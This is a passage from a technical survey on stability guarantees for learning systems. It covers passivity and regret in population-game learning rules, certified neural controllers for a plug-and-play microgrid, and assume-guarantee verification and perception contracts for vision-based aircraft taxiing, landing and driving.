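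A lag of more than 90 degrees makes the reward negative. In the 2025 paper by Abdelraouf and colleagues, replicator dynamics receives a smoothed, and therefore delayed, version of the same two payoffs. The average reward falls to about −0.106, and regret with respect to the game's actual payoffs grows without limit. The learning rule is unchanged and still has finite regret with respect to the payoffs it receives. The certified component therefore has to include any delay between the game and the learner.

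### Contractive games

Regret concerns one learner facing an arbitrary stream of payoffs. To show where the whole loop ends up, the analyst also needs a condition on the game. A game is contractive if

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0 for all strategies x and y,

and strictly contractive if equality holds only when x = y. Congestion is the typical case: when drivers move from one road to another, the road they join gets slower relative to the one they left. A strictly contractive game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, x*.

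A learner with finite regret converges to it. Setting x̄ = x* in the passivity inequality gives

dV/dt ≤ F(x)·(x − x*) < F(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0

whenever x differs from x*. The strict inequality in the middle comes from the game, and the last step is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The storage therefore falls until the learner reaches x*. For replicator dynamics this requires every action to start with a positive share. The argument is a version of the passivity theorem, because a contractive game with its sign reversed is itself passive.

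If the game is contractive but not strictly contractive, the learner may never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the product in the definition is zero for every pair of strategies. Neither the game nor replicator dynamics dissipates anything, so the storage stays constant and the shares of the three actions circle the equilibrium forever. Replicator dynamics also fails to converge in other zero-sum games.

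An extra memory can supply the missing dissipation. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, add a linear filter that runs alongside the running total. Rules with such additional memory are called higher-order. For rock-paper-scissors they use the filter

(2s + 3)/(s² + 3s + 2) = 1/(s + 1) + 1/(s + 2),

which is the sum of two fading memories of past payoffs and gives recent payoffs extra weight. They prove that if the filter is strictly passive, the learner returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance in any contractive game, provided that the equilibrium is isolated and uses every action. They extend the result to large disturbances only for strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix.

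The 2025 paper instead applies a filter to the player's own strategy, which in effect penalizes the player for departing from its recent play. This version also converges in zero-sum games where the original does not, and it keeps finite regret.

### Which rules each kind of passivity admits

No single definition of passivity covers every useful learning rule. Researchers have therefore developed several, which differ in the signals they multiply together:

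| Property | Signals in the supply rate | Rules that have it | Rules that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity towards every fixed strategy | Payoff, and strategy minus a fixed strategy | Replicator, direct projection | Smith, BNN, exponential replicator |
| Equilibrium-independent passivity | Deviations of both from any resting point | Replicator, direct projection, exponential replicator | Smith, BNN |
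| δ-passivity | Rates of change of both | Smith, BNN, logit | Replicator |
| Incremental passivity | Differences between any two runs | Direct projection | Replicator |
| Counterclockwise dissipativity, through positive correlation | Payoff, and rate of change of strategy | Replicator, Smith, BNN, best response | Logit |

Direct projection moves the strategy in the direction of the payoffs as far as the limits on probabilities allow. The exponential replicator gives old payoffs less and less weight. Logit players move towards a strategy that gives every action some probability and better actions more, while best-response players move only towards the action that currently pays most. Incremental passivity is in one respect the most demanding of the first four properties, because Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that it implies both δ-passivity and equilibrium-independent passivity.

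Park, Shamma and Martins (2018), in *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, prove that replicator dynamics is not δ-passive. Any suitable storage function would have to equal half the variance of the payoffs across the population, plus a term that depends only on x. It would also have to fall as the population learns when payoffs are held constant. But if 10% of players start out using the better of two actions, the variance rises as others switch to it, until the population is evenly split. The extra term cannot offset this rise, because the payoff difference can be arbitrarily large.

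This failure matters when payoffs respond to the population with a delay. Park and colleagues simulated a three-action game with smoothed payoffs, in which crowded actions have lower payoffs. BNN dynamics converged to the equilibrium, while replicator dynamics kept oscillating around it.

Even δ-passivity does not protect against delays in carrying out a decision. *Tuning Rate of Strategy Revision in Population Games* (Park, 2022) considers robots that must travel to a new location before they can take up a new task. When Park simulates Smith dynamics in a strictly contractive version of rock-paper-scissors with these travel times, the population oscillates. Halving the rate at which robots reconsider their choice makes the oscillation smaller. Park's algorithm lowers this rate step by step until the population converges. It works because a lower rate slows changes in the share of robots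 in transit more than it slows changes in strategy. Halving the rate cuts Park's upper bound on how fast the share in transit changes to a quarter, but cuts his bound for strategy only to a half.

### A proof that barely uses the rule

Counterclockwise dissipativity comes closest to being independent of the learning rule. The learner only needs to satisfy positive correlation, which means that p·(dx/dt) is positive whenever the strategy x is changing, where p is the vector of payoffs. Players then move on balance towards actions that currently pay more. A rule is well-behaved if it also comes to rest exactly when no action pays more than those in use. Pure replicator dynamics fails this second condition only because it never adopts an unused action, and adding a small amount of Smith dynamics corrects this.

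In *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, Jeng and Martins (2026) require the game to have a potential, a single function f that rises at the rate p·(dx/dt) as players switch. For every well-behaved rule, f therefore keeps rising until the population reaches a Nash equilibrium. The gap between f and its maximum is the Lyapunov function, which depends only on the game. Jeng and Martins extend this construction to payoffs with memory. Their Lyapunov function also limits how far the population can stray on its way to equilibrium, which earlier results for the same class of rules did not do.

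One application is a road network with three routes, where drivers pay a temporary toll on any route whose congestion is growing. In simulations with BNN dynamics, Smith dynamics and a close approximation of replicator dynamics, the population reached the same equilibrium from all four starting points, with a quarter of the drivers on the first route, half on the second and a quarter on the third. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório and colleagues, 2025) combines counterclockwise dissipativity with δ-passivity to cover populations that mix best response with other rules and receive smoothed, extrapolated or approximately delayed payoffs.

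Potential games and contractive games overlap, and congestion games are often both. Rock-paper-scissors is contractive but has no potential. A game in which everyone gains by making the same choice can have a potential without being contractive. The potential may then have several peaks, and a well-behaved population can settle on one of the lower ones.

An outside observer can partly check positive correlation while the system is running. For a population, the observer only needs to multiply each action's payoff by the rate at which its share is changing and add up the results. This is harder for a single player, because the observer sees the player's actions but not the probabilities of choosing them.

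### Why a non-passive modification is risky

Passivity matters more for learners than for converters, where it is often only a convenience for the proof. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) show in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* that if the filter added to replicator dynamics is stable but not passive, then for any number of actions from three upwards there is a strictly contractive game whose equilibrium is unstable.

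The proof constructs the game using a frequency at which the non-passive filter has a negative real part. The modified learner gives back energy at that frequency, so a game designed to circulate payoffs at nearly the same frequency makes the disturbance grow. In the worked example the filter is 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)), two smoothing stages in series, whose real part is negative above √2 radians per unit of time. The game resembles rock-paper-scissors, but a win has a payoff of about 2.74, a loss −2.59 and a tie −0.15. Standard replicator dynamics would converge in this game, but with the filter a small disturbance grows by about 17% per cycle.

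The same filter is harmless in every strictly contractive matrix game with two actions. So a non-passive learner can be safe in a particular game, just as a non-passive converter can be stable on a particular grid. But a supplier who doesn't know which game the learner will face needs passivity to guarantee stability in all of them.

Outside contractive games, even a passive filter may not help. In some games, an action becomes more attractive as more players adopt it. Abdelraouf and colleagues describe equilibria in such games that no stable filter of the type they study can stabilize. With the right settings, the exponential replicator can settle in any smooth game, but generally only near a Nash equilibrium. Making it more precise brings it closer to equilibrium but can make it unstable.

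### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With two actions, the only possible change in strategy is to move players from one action to the other, so the test for a contractive game is a single sum:

3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1.

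The sum is negative, so the game is strictly contractive. Its only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Every learner that has finite regret and starts with a nonzero probability of defecting therefore converges to defection, and gets a payoff of 1 when 3 was available. Every two-action game has a potential, so the same is true of every well-behaved rule.

The numbers can be worked out for replicator dynamics. If x is the share that cooperates, cooperating pays 3x and defecting pays 1 + 4x, so

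dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

A population that starts evenly split has an average payoff of 2.25. After about four units of time, only 1% still cooperate and the average is close to 1. Each learner's accumulated regret approaches ln 2, or 0.69, which is the bound the storage function gives for two equally likely actions. The population, though, loses almost 2 per unit of time compared with full cooperation. Regret doesn't include this loss, because it measures only how much better one player could have done with the payoffs taken as given, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

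A rule without finite regret can do better here. The exponential replicator, with its standard settings, settles at about 23% of players cooperating and an average payoff of 1.63. Some players keep cooperating because the rule never fully abandons an inferior action, not because it takes the group's payoff into account.

Contractiveness does not cause the defection either. If the lone defector received 3.5 instead of 5, the sum would be 0.5 and the convergence theorem would no longer apply, but replicator dynamics would still end in defection. More generally, as Abdelraouf and Shamma recall, when all players have vanishing average regret, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such pattern is for everyone to defect.

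The loss is often smaller. In Jeng and Martins's road network, every driver's delay at equilibrium is 8. Sending 46% of drivers along the first route, 41% along the second and 13% along the third would reduce the average to about 7.7. Convergence to equilibrium is guaranteed in both games, but how good the equilibrium is has to be calculated separately.

### Learners outside the theory

All these results assume that a learner responds to payoffs alone. A player who models the others may accept a lower payoff now to influence what they do later. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. Both receive 3 in every round, but defecting against a cooperating partner would have given them 5, so each player's regret grows by 2 per round without limit. A certifier who required finite regret would reject both players, although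 they receive three times as much as the learners that pass.

The theory also assumes that the learner pursues the payoffs in the equations. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the sum of both players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6, mutual defection 2 and a mixed outcome 5. The test gives 6 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −2, so this game is strictly contractive too, but replicator dynamics now converges to full cooperation because the goal has changed, even though the learning rule is the same. If the goal changes during play, the equilibrium moves, but the storage function still measures the distance to the old equilibrium, where the learner no longer has a reason to stay.

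Finally, the list of actions is fixed. A driver who bribes the toll operator, or a player who alters the record of payoffs, takes an action that has no entry in x. Regret compares the learner only with the listed actions, and after such an action F no longer predicts anyone's payoff.

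## Neural controllers in a microgrid: a gain bound that holds throughout training

The guarantees for players in a game hold only for certain learning rules and a fixed list of actions. Engineers can instead build a guarantee into a neural controller's architecture, so that it holds for every setting of the weights. Training can then use any data, reward or learning rule without breaking it. In *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) do this for networks whose members can join and leave during operation, and test the design on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators.

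### Free parametrization

In the amplifier loop, learning invalidated the certificate by raising the first component's gain from 1.5 to 1.8. Suppose instead that this component multiplies its input by 1.5·tanh θ, where θ is the number that training adjusts. Since tanh θ always lies between −1 and 1, the gain stays below 1.5 for every θ, although training may still produce a bad value of θ.

Engineers use the term "free parametrization" for such a map from unconstrained numbers to components that all satisfy a guarantee. Ordinary gradient descent works on the unconstrained numbers, and the guarantee holds even if training stops early.

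Networks with memory need a more complicated map. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, provide one for a network that solves the following equation at every time step:

w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b).

Here u is the input, x is the internal state, w holds the neurons' outputs and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network's output and next state are weighted sums of x, w and u, plus constants. The network has the desired gain bound if its weights satisfy a certain matrix inequality. Earlier methods enforced such inequalities at each training step, which restricted them to fairly small networks. Revay and colleagues instead calculate the weights from unconstrained numbers, using formulas that ensure the inequality holds. They compare this to writing a matrix as VVᵀ, which is positive semidefinite whatever V is. The underlying class of networks includes all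 deep feedforward networks and all stable linear systems.

Solving for w is slow, and the network cannot process a long sequence in parallel. *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by stacking linear systems with nonlinear functions between them. An earlier paper on this architecture, *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025), contrasts the architecture's fixed gain bound with an unconstrained linear model, whose worst-case amplification depends on training. Zakwan and colleagues also warn that a controller designed in continuous time can lose its gain bound when engineers convert it to discrete time to run on a computer.

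### Acting on the disturbance alone

The simplest way to use such a controller is to apply the gain test from the amplifier loop to the controller and the plant, which is the system under control. This can be very restrictive. Take a plant with

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where u is the control action and w is a disturbance. Its gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the gain test allows a controller that acts on x a gain of less than 0.5.

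Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, avoid this restriction with an older idea called internal model control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the state from past states and its own past actions, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. If the model is exact, the difference is the disturbance, and the controller responds only to that. Its actions cannot influence the disturbance, so there is no loop in which signals could grow. If the plant is already stable, any stable controller of this form keeps it stable. Furieri and colleagues also prove that every controller that keeps the plant stable has an equivalent in this form.

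Suppose the controller in the example amplifies each disturbance by pushing in the same direction with five times the disturbance's size. After a single disturbance of 1, the state goes from 1 to 5.5, then to 2.75 and 1.38, and decays toward zero. If the controller instead multiplied the state itself by 5, the state would grow 5.5-fold at every step.

This guarantee is nominal, meaning it assumes an exact model. Suppose the plant's true coefficient is 0.6 but the model still uses 0.5. The difference between measurement and prediction now contains a tenth of the previous state as well as the disturbance, which restores the feedback loop. With a factor of 5, the state eventually grows by about 7% per step.

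Furieri and colleagues therefore add a small-gain margin for model error. The system remains stable if

γ_M < 1/(γ_Δ(γ_F + 1)),

where γ_M is the controller's gain, γ_Δ the gain of the model error and γ_F the gain of the true plant. In the example γ_Δ is 0.1 and γ_F is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so any controller gain below 2.86 is safe. This is cautious, since a controller that simply multiplies the difference by a positive factor is stable up to a factor of 4. The limit rises without bound as the model improves, whereas the ordinary gain test would keep its limit of 0.5 even with a perfect model.

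### Combining local bounds

Saccani and colleagues extend this design to a network of subsystems. They assume that baseline controllers already keep the network stable, including when subsystems join or leave in ways the baseline design accepts. To improve on the baseline, each subsystem gets a neural operator, which turns one stream of signals into another. The operator receives the local difference between measurement and prediction and the outputs of neighbouring operators, and its output corrects the baseline's control action.

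A free parametrization gives each operator a prescribed local gain, but the stability argument needs a bound on the combined gain of all the operators, from the reconstructed disturbances to the corrections. The operators also send signals to one another, so the local gains must be low enough to keep the combined gain within its target.

Saccani and colleagues illustrate this with two operators, whose inputs v and outputs z satisfy

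v₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.4z₂ + e₁ and v₂ = 0.2z₁ − 0.3z₂ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the reconstructed disturbances. The outputs are also the corrections, and the target for the combined gain is 1. Each operator has a storage function that rises by at most γᵢ²vᵢ² − zᵢ² per step, where γᵢ is its local gain. Let both local gains be 0.458, and multiply both inequalities by 1.193. Since 1.193 × 0.458² = 0.25, the weighted sum of the storage functions rises by at most

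0.25‖v‖² − 1.193‖z‖².

The coupling coefficients can multiply ‖z‖² by at most 0.52. Using the general inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ (4/3)‖a‖² + 4‖b‖², this gives

0.25‖v‖² ≤ (1/3) × 0.52‖z‖² + ‖e‖² ≈ 0.173‖z‖² + ‖e‖².

The weighted storage therefore rises by at most ‖e‖² − 1.02‖z‖² per step. Over any period, the total squared correction cannot exceed the total squared disturbance plus the initial storage, so the combined gain is at most 1.

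The figure of 0.52 depends on the whole coupling matrix, so this network-wide version needs information from every subsystem. A neighbour-based version needs only sums of the absolute coupling coefficients. The first operator's output reaches the two inputs with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and its own input receives a total weight of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The corresponding sums for the second operator are 0.7 and 0.5. In this example the rule for the local gains is

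γᵢ = √(cᵢ/αᵢ), with αᵢ > 1 + outgoing weight and cᵢ < 1/(1 + incoming weight).

With c₁ = c₂ = 0.25 and each αᵢ set 0.02 above its minimum, the local gains are 0.371 and 0.381. They are lower than 0.458 because the rule uses less information, although in other networks the neighbour-based version can allow higher gains. Both versions leave a margin here. Plain amplifiers would have a combined gain of about 0.50 with the neighbour-based gains and about 0.67 with gains of 0.458.

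Saccani and colleagues express cᵢ and αᵢ through further unconstrained parameters, so training can also set how much gain each subsystem gets, and these values don't have to be chosen by hand.

### When a subsystem joins or leaves

Suppose a new subsystem connects to two existing ones. In the neighbour-based version, only these three have new coupling sums, so they calculate new local gains and rebuild their operators, while all other controllers stay the same. The two existing subsystems keep their trained parameters, and the new one can start with any parameters. Saccani and colleagues prove that the combined gain still meets the original target, so the guarantee holds without retraining. The affected subsystems can retrain later to improve performance.

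In the network-wide version, a new connection can change the bound on the whole coupling matrix, so every subsystem may need a new gain. Designers who know every possible configuration in advance can avoid this by using the worst-case bound, but the local gains are then lower than most configurations require.

Saccani and colleagues compare the two versions on their microgrid when it has six generating units. For a combined gain of 1, the highest local gain that all six units can share is 0.289 in the neighbour-based version and 0.295 in the network-wide one. The difference is larger in networks where a few subsystems have many neighbours. By the same formulas, a hub connected to nine other subsystems would allow a shared gain of 0.105 in the neighbour-based version and 0.25 in the network-wide one. They use the neighbour-based version because the network-wide one raises the microgrid's limit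 so little.

The guarantee restarts from the network's current state after every change, so it does not rule out deviations that build up over an endless series of rapid changes.

### The microgrid experiment

The simulated microgrid runs on direct current, and each generating unit feeds it through a converter. The baseline controllers rely on passivity, as do many connection rules for converters. The neural layer adds a correction to each converter's voltage command. Each unit's operator is a small recurrent equilibrium network with six internal states. The target for the combined gain is 25.

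Saccani and colleagues trained all the operators together on several load changes and network configurations, including those with the unit that would join later. They then simulated a sequence of events and compared the result with the baseline alone over the 0.4 seconds after each event:

| Event | Reduction in peak voltage deviation | Reduction in total squared voltage error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 6 joins at 4 seconds | 60.1% | 15.3% |
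| Load increases at 8 seconds | 59.1% | 76.1% |
| Unit 3 leaves at 12 seconds | 56.4% | 72.4% |

When unit 6 joined, only units 1, 5 and 6 had to recalculate their gains, and when unit 3 left, only units 1 and 4 did. The comparison includes no other method for improving on the baseline, and the controllers had trained on configurations like those in the test.

The controllers' internal model is linear, but the simulated loads are not, so the nominal guarantee does not strictly apply. Saccani and colleagues could not find gain bounds that hold at all voltages, but if every voltage stays within 10 volts of its reference, the plant's gain is at most 14.26 and the model error's gain is at most 0.000022. With a controller gain of 25, the small-gain product is 0.000022 × (1 + 14.26) × 25, or about 0.008, far below the limit of 1. (The paper gives a controller gain of 10 for this check, but its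 result of 0.0085 fits a gain of 25.) On these figures, even a controller gain of nearly 3,000 would satisfy the condition.

This wide margin depends on the voltages staying within the 10-volt band, which the stability proof does not guarantee. Training penalized departures from the band, and Saccani and colleagues checked afterwards that the simulated voltages had stayed inside it. With model error, the certificate therefore rests partly on simulation results. The model error was also unusually small, because the controllers received the correct loads and connections after each event, leaving the nonlinearity of the loads as the only source of error. Late or wrong load data would increase γ_Δ and reduce the margin.

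### Checking a matrix inequality during training

Engineers can check the network as training proceeds instead of restricting it in advance. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) model the plant as a linear system connected to a block that contains its nonlinearities and unknown dynamics. They model the neural controller the same way, with its activation functions in the block. If a certain matrix inequality has a solution, the plant and controller together are dissipative, and the solution gives the storage function.

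After each step of reinforcement learning, their algorithm looks for a solution. If it finds none, it moves the controller's parameters to nearby values for which one exists. Unlike the design of Saccani and colleagues, this method doesn't need a baseline controller that already stabilizes the plant.

Junnarkar and colleagues first tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum, with a reward that penalized only the torque used. Two kinds of unconstrained network soon learned to apply no torque, which earns a nearly perfect reward but does not stabilize the pendulum. The certified neural controller kept the pendulum stable with about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee, although it took longer to bring the pendulum upright.

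The second test used a flexible metal rod fixed upright on a cart. The certificate guarantees a gain of at most 0.99 from disturbances to the cart's position and speed. Junnarkar and colleagues derived it from a simpler model with a rigid rod, allowing for enough model error to cover the flexible one. The certified network earned much more reward than the linear controller, and nearly as much as an unconstrained network of the same type. Penalizing violations of the inequality instead of correcting them worked about as well on the pendulum, but on the rod, a penalty strong enough to produce a certifiable controller cut the reward to about a quarter.

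The main drawback is the computation each correction requires, which grows with the sixth power of the combined number of plant states and neurons. Doubling both multiplies it by 64. The certified networks had only 16 neurons, and training on the pendulum became unstable with 32. Checking only every twentieth step saved time but raised the controller's average cost from 0.02 to 0.23 of the maximum. The certificate also applies to continuous time, so, as Junnarkar and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly cover their discrete-time simulations.

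Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, start from the plant's interface instead. They train networks to represent a storage function and a supply rate for the plant, then use a solver to search for states where the dissipativity inequality fails. They add each failure to the training data and repeat until the solver finds none. They then use a formula to derive the controller from the supply rate, and this controller stabilizes any plant that has the same dissipativity property.

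### How much of the inside can stay unknown

An outsider who relies on the design of Saccani and colleagues needs to know the architecture, because the proof depends on it, but not the weights, the learning rule or the reward. Nobody can confirm the gain bound by watching inputs and outputs, so somebody has to check that the software calculates the weights through the free parametrization. If a supplier built the network another way, the proof does not cover it, which excludes most general-purpose models.

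The microgrid controller partly avoids this restriction. The certified operator sets only the maximum size of each correction. A second, ordinary neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which multiplies that size and determines the correction's direction. Since this multiplication can never make the correction larger, the gain bound holds whatever the second network does, and any program that outputs a number in the same range could replace it. The units send each other only the certified signals from before the multiplication, so the second network doesn't affect how the local bounds combine either.

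The design also requires a detailed model of each unit's dynamics and its connections to its neighbours, and the baseline has to be stable before anyone adds a neural layer.

Even then, the guarantee does not keep the state within acceptable limits. In the earlier example, the absurd controller turned a disturbance of 1 into a deviation of 5.5 without breaking its guarantee. In the microgrid, with a controller gain of 25 and a plant gain of 14.26, the neural layer could amplify a disturbance more than 350-fold.

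Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, try to add such limits during training. Their algorithm copies each simulated trajectory and moves any part of the copy that breaks a limit to the nearest permitted value. It then trains the controller to follow the corrected copies, and repeats. If the trajectories and their copies coincide, the controller respects the limits on all the training examples, but they have no proof that this will happen. If training stops before it does, the system is still stable but may exceed its limits. In simulations, the method produced smaller violations than penalizing them in the reward, but also more cautious control.

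## Aircraft and cars with learned vision: what the rest of the system needs from it

The microgrid's gain bound came from the architecture of its neural operators. Engineers can rarely derive a bound this way for a network that interprets camera images. Such a network may have millions of parameters, and its input is hard to describe mathematically, because no formula separates the images a camera could take of a taxiway from all other images. A slight change in the light can also change the output greatly, so any gain bound would probably be too loose to be useful.

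*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models every part of a system except the neural network and calculates what the network would have to output for the whole system to be safe. Its example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and in which direction it points, and a controller steers according to these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

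### The basic assume-guarantee rule

Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, and M₂ the camera and the network. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The basic assume-guarantee rule has two premises:

1. ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: the controller and aircraft are safe in any system that satisfies A.
2. ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: the camera and network satisfy A in any surroundings.

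It follows that ⟨true, M₁‖M₂, P⟩ holds, where M₁‖M₂ is the two parts running together. Whoever designs the controller can assume A, which whoever trains the network must ensure. The reasoning is not circular, because the premise about the vision does not rely on any guarantee from the controller.

If A is too strict, a network can violate it and still be safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculate the weakest assumption, which M₂ satisfies exactly when the whole system is safe. They adapt an algorithm for ordinary software components that Păsăreanu and two co-authors published in 2002.

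### Calculating the weakest assumption

A tiny version of the taxiing problem has three lateral positions and ignores the aircraft's heading. The controller steers one position right if the network estimates "left", one position left if it estimates "right", and straight on if it estimates "centre". The aircraft starts in the centre.

| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
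|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to centre | Stays left | Leaves the taxiway |
| Centre | Moves to right | Stays in centre | Moves to left |
| Right | Leaves the taxiway | Stays right | Moves to centre |

With perfect estimates, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues make this check first, so that any remaining danger comes from the vision. Their algorithm then takes five steps:

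1. Add an error state for leaving the taxiway, and hide every signal except the true positions and the estimates. In the tiny version, this hides the steering commands.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden step or a change in the true position leads there, the state before it also counts as an error, because the network cannot prevent what follows. For an aircraft on the left, the estimate "right" triggers a hidden command to steer left, so the estimate itself now leads to the error.
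3. Group together the states that the same visible signals could lead to. If any state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
4. Add a harmless extra state for sequences that M₁ never produces, such as a jump from left to right in one step. The assumption does not need to restrict them.
5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

The only remaining restrictions are that the network must not output "right" when the aircraft is on the left, or "left" when it is on the right. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network is safe in this system. A network that always outputs "centre" satisfies both restrictions, although it gives no information about the aircraft's position. A network that is correct 999 times in 1,000 fails if its one mistake is to confuse the left edge with the right.

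The model that Păsăreanu and colleagues use also includes three headings, which makes mistakes harder to correct. One unnecessary right turn from the centre leaves the aircraft in the right-hand third of the taxiway, pointing right. It then breaks one of the limits unless the next estimate produces a left turn. Three of the nine possible estimates produce one, including two that are wrong. For example, the network can wrongly place the aircraft in the centre as long as it gets the heading right. Păsăreanu and colleagues convert such cases into local specifications, which engineers can test one image at a time. Their industrial partner uses the specifications to help write requirements for the network.

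With three lateral positions, the weakest assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 positions, the network has 303 possible estimates, the assumption has 301 states, and the model has 92,709. The calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. It does not use the network itself, so the network's size does not affect it.

### A monitor without the true position

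Nobody can prove that a vision network like TaxiNet satisfies the assumption made about it. A runtime monitor can instead enforce the assumption by stopping the system at the first forbidden estimate, but this requires knowing the aircraft's true position, which the network is there to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate an assumption that refers only to the estimates.

The monitor then must infer where the aircraft is. This is easy in the tiny version, because the aircraft starts in the centre and each command has exactly one result. After the estimate "left", the aircraft must be on the right, so the monitor forbids a second "left". The published taxiing model works the same way, and the 7 states of its assumption match the 7 combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach.

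If the aircraft could start in any of the three positions, the monitor would reject many more correct estimates. "Left" is dangerous if the aircraft is on the right, and "right" is dangerous if it is on the left, so the monitor could allow only "centre". It would stop an aircraft on the left even if the network correctly output "left". Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding signals can only make the assumption stricter, sometimes so strict that no network can satisfy it. A gust of wind that the model omits is worse, because the monitor then infers the wrong position and may allow an estimate that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

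The monitor may also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often by running two versions of the network on 11,108 images. For both versions, the probability of a forbidden estimate approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but it does so more slowly for the more accurate one.

The error rates in their appendix explain why. When the aircraft is centred and straight, the network wrongly estimates 30% of the time that it is pointing left, which nearly always causes an unnecessary right turn. The network then triggers the left turn needed to correct this only 74% of the time. Together with the less common mistake in the other direction, these errors would cause the monitor to stop the aircraft by the second estimate in nearly 8% of runs. The aircraft stays safe in the model, but often only because the monitor stops it.

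### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption takes no account of how the actual network behaves. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois starts from the network's behaviour instead. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a perception contract M gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of allowed estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every environment under consideration, the network's estimate in state x belongs to M(x).
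- **Correctness:** the system is safe even if the estimate at each step can be any member of M(x).

If both hold, the real system is safe, because the safety proof already allowed for the real estimate at every step. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. In the tiny taxiing example, the largest correct contract allows the estimates "left" and "centre" when the aircraft is on the left, all three estimates when it is in the centre, and "centre" and "right" when it is on the right.

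Correctness depends only on the contract and the known equations of the controller and vehicle. To prove it, Li and colleagues compute a set containing every state the system could reach under the contract, and check that this set stays within the safety limits. Conformance depends on the network, the camera and the weather, so they can only check it on data.

The contract is learned from samples of the network's estimates in different states and environments. One regression predicts the typical estimate in each state, and another finds a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates. The number of samples determines how far the true share could plausibly fall below the observed share. Being 99.9% confident that it is at most one percentage point lower requires ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500 samples.

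If the correctness proof fails, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller sets, removes environments where the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract. It continues until it has either a correct contract for the remaining environments or a set of starting states from which the system breaks its limits.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network locates known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into a position and heading. The two environmental variables are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

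After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a correct contract for starting positions within a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. It had excluded much of the dimmest and brightest light, as well as some conditions close to normal lighting, where glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions stayed within the limits, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions did not.

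The contract contained 92.4% of the network's estimates, but the safety theorem requires it to contain all of them. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed, so about 14 per landing did not. The landings probably succeeded because one bad estimate moves the aircraft only slightly before the next one arrives. In one landing, the aircraft left the set of states calculated in the proof but stayed within the safety limits.

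In the second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in a simulated laboratory with varying fog and light. Its vision system was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance and achieved 72.4%. The algorithm needed 23 rounds and kept only a region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulated flights within that region were safe, and 93.6% of the estimates along them conformed. Outside the region, 19 of 20 flights failed.

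In both studies, the method was good at identifying dangerous conditions, which is useful even without a complete proof. But the proof applies to a network that always conforms, and neither of the real networks always did.

### Correcting the estimates while driving

A perception contract cannot be used directly while a vehicle is moving, because it starts from the true state, which the vehicle does not know. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse the contract by calculating, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. They then select the riskiest of these states and give the controller the estimate that a perfect sensor would produce in that state. For example, if the car ahead could be 20 to 30 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 20 metres away.

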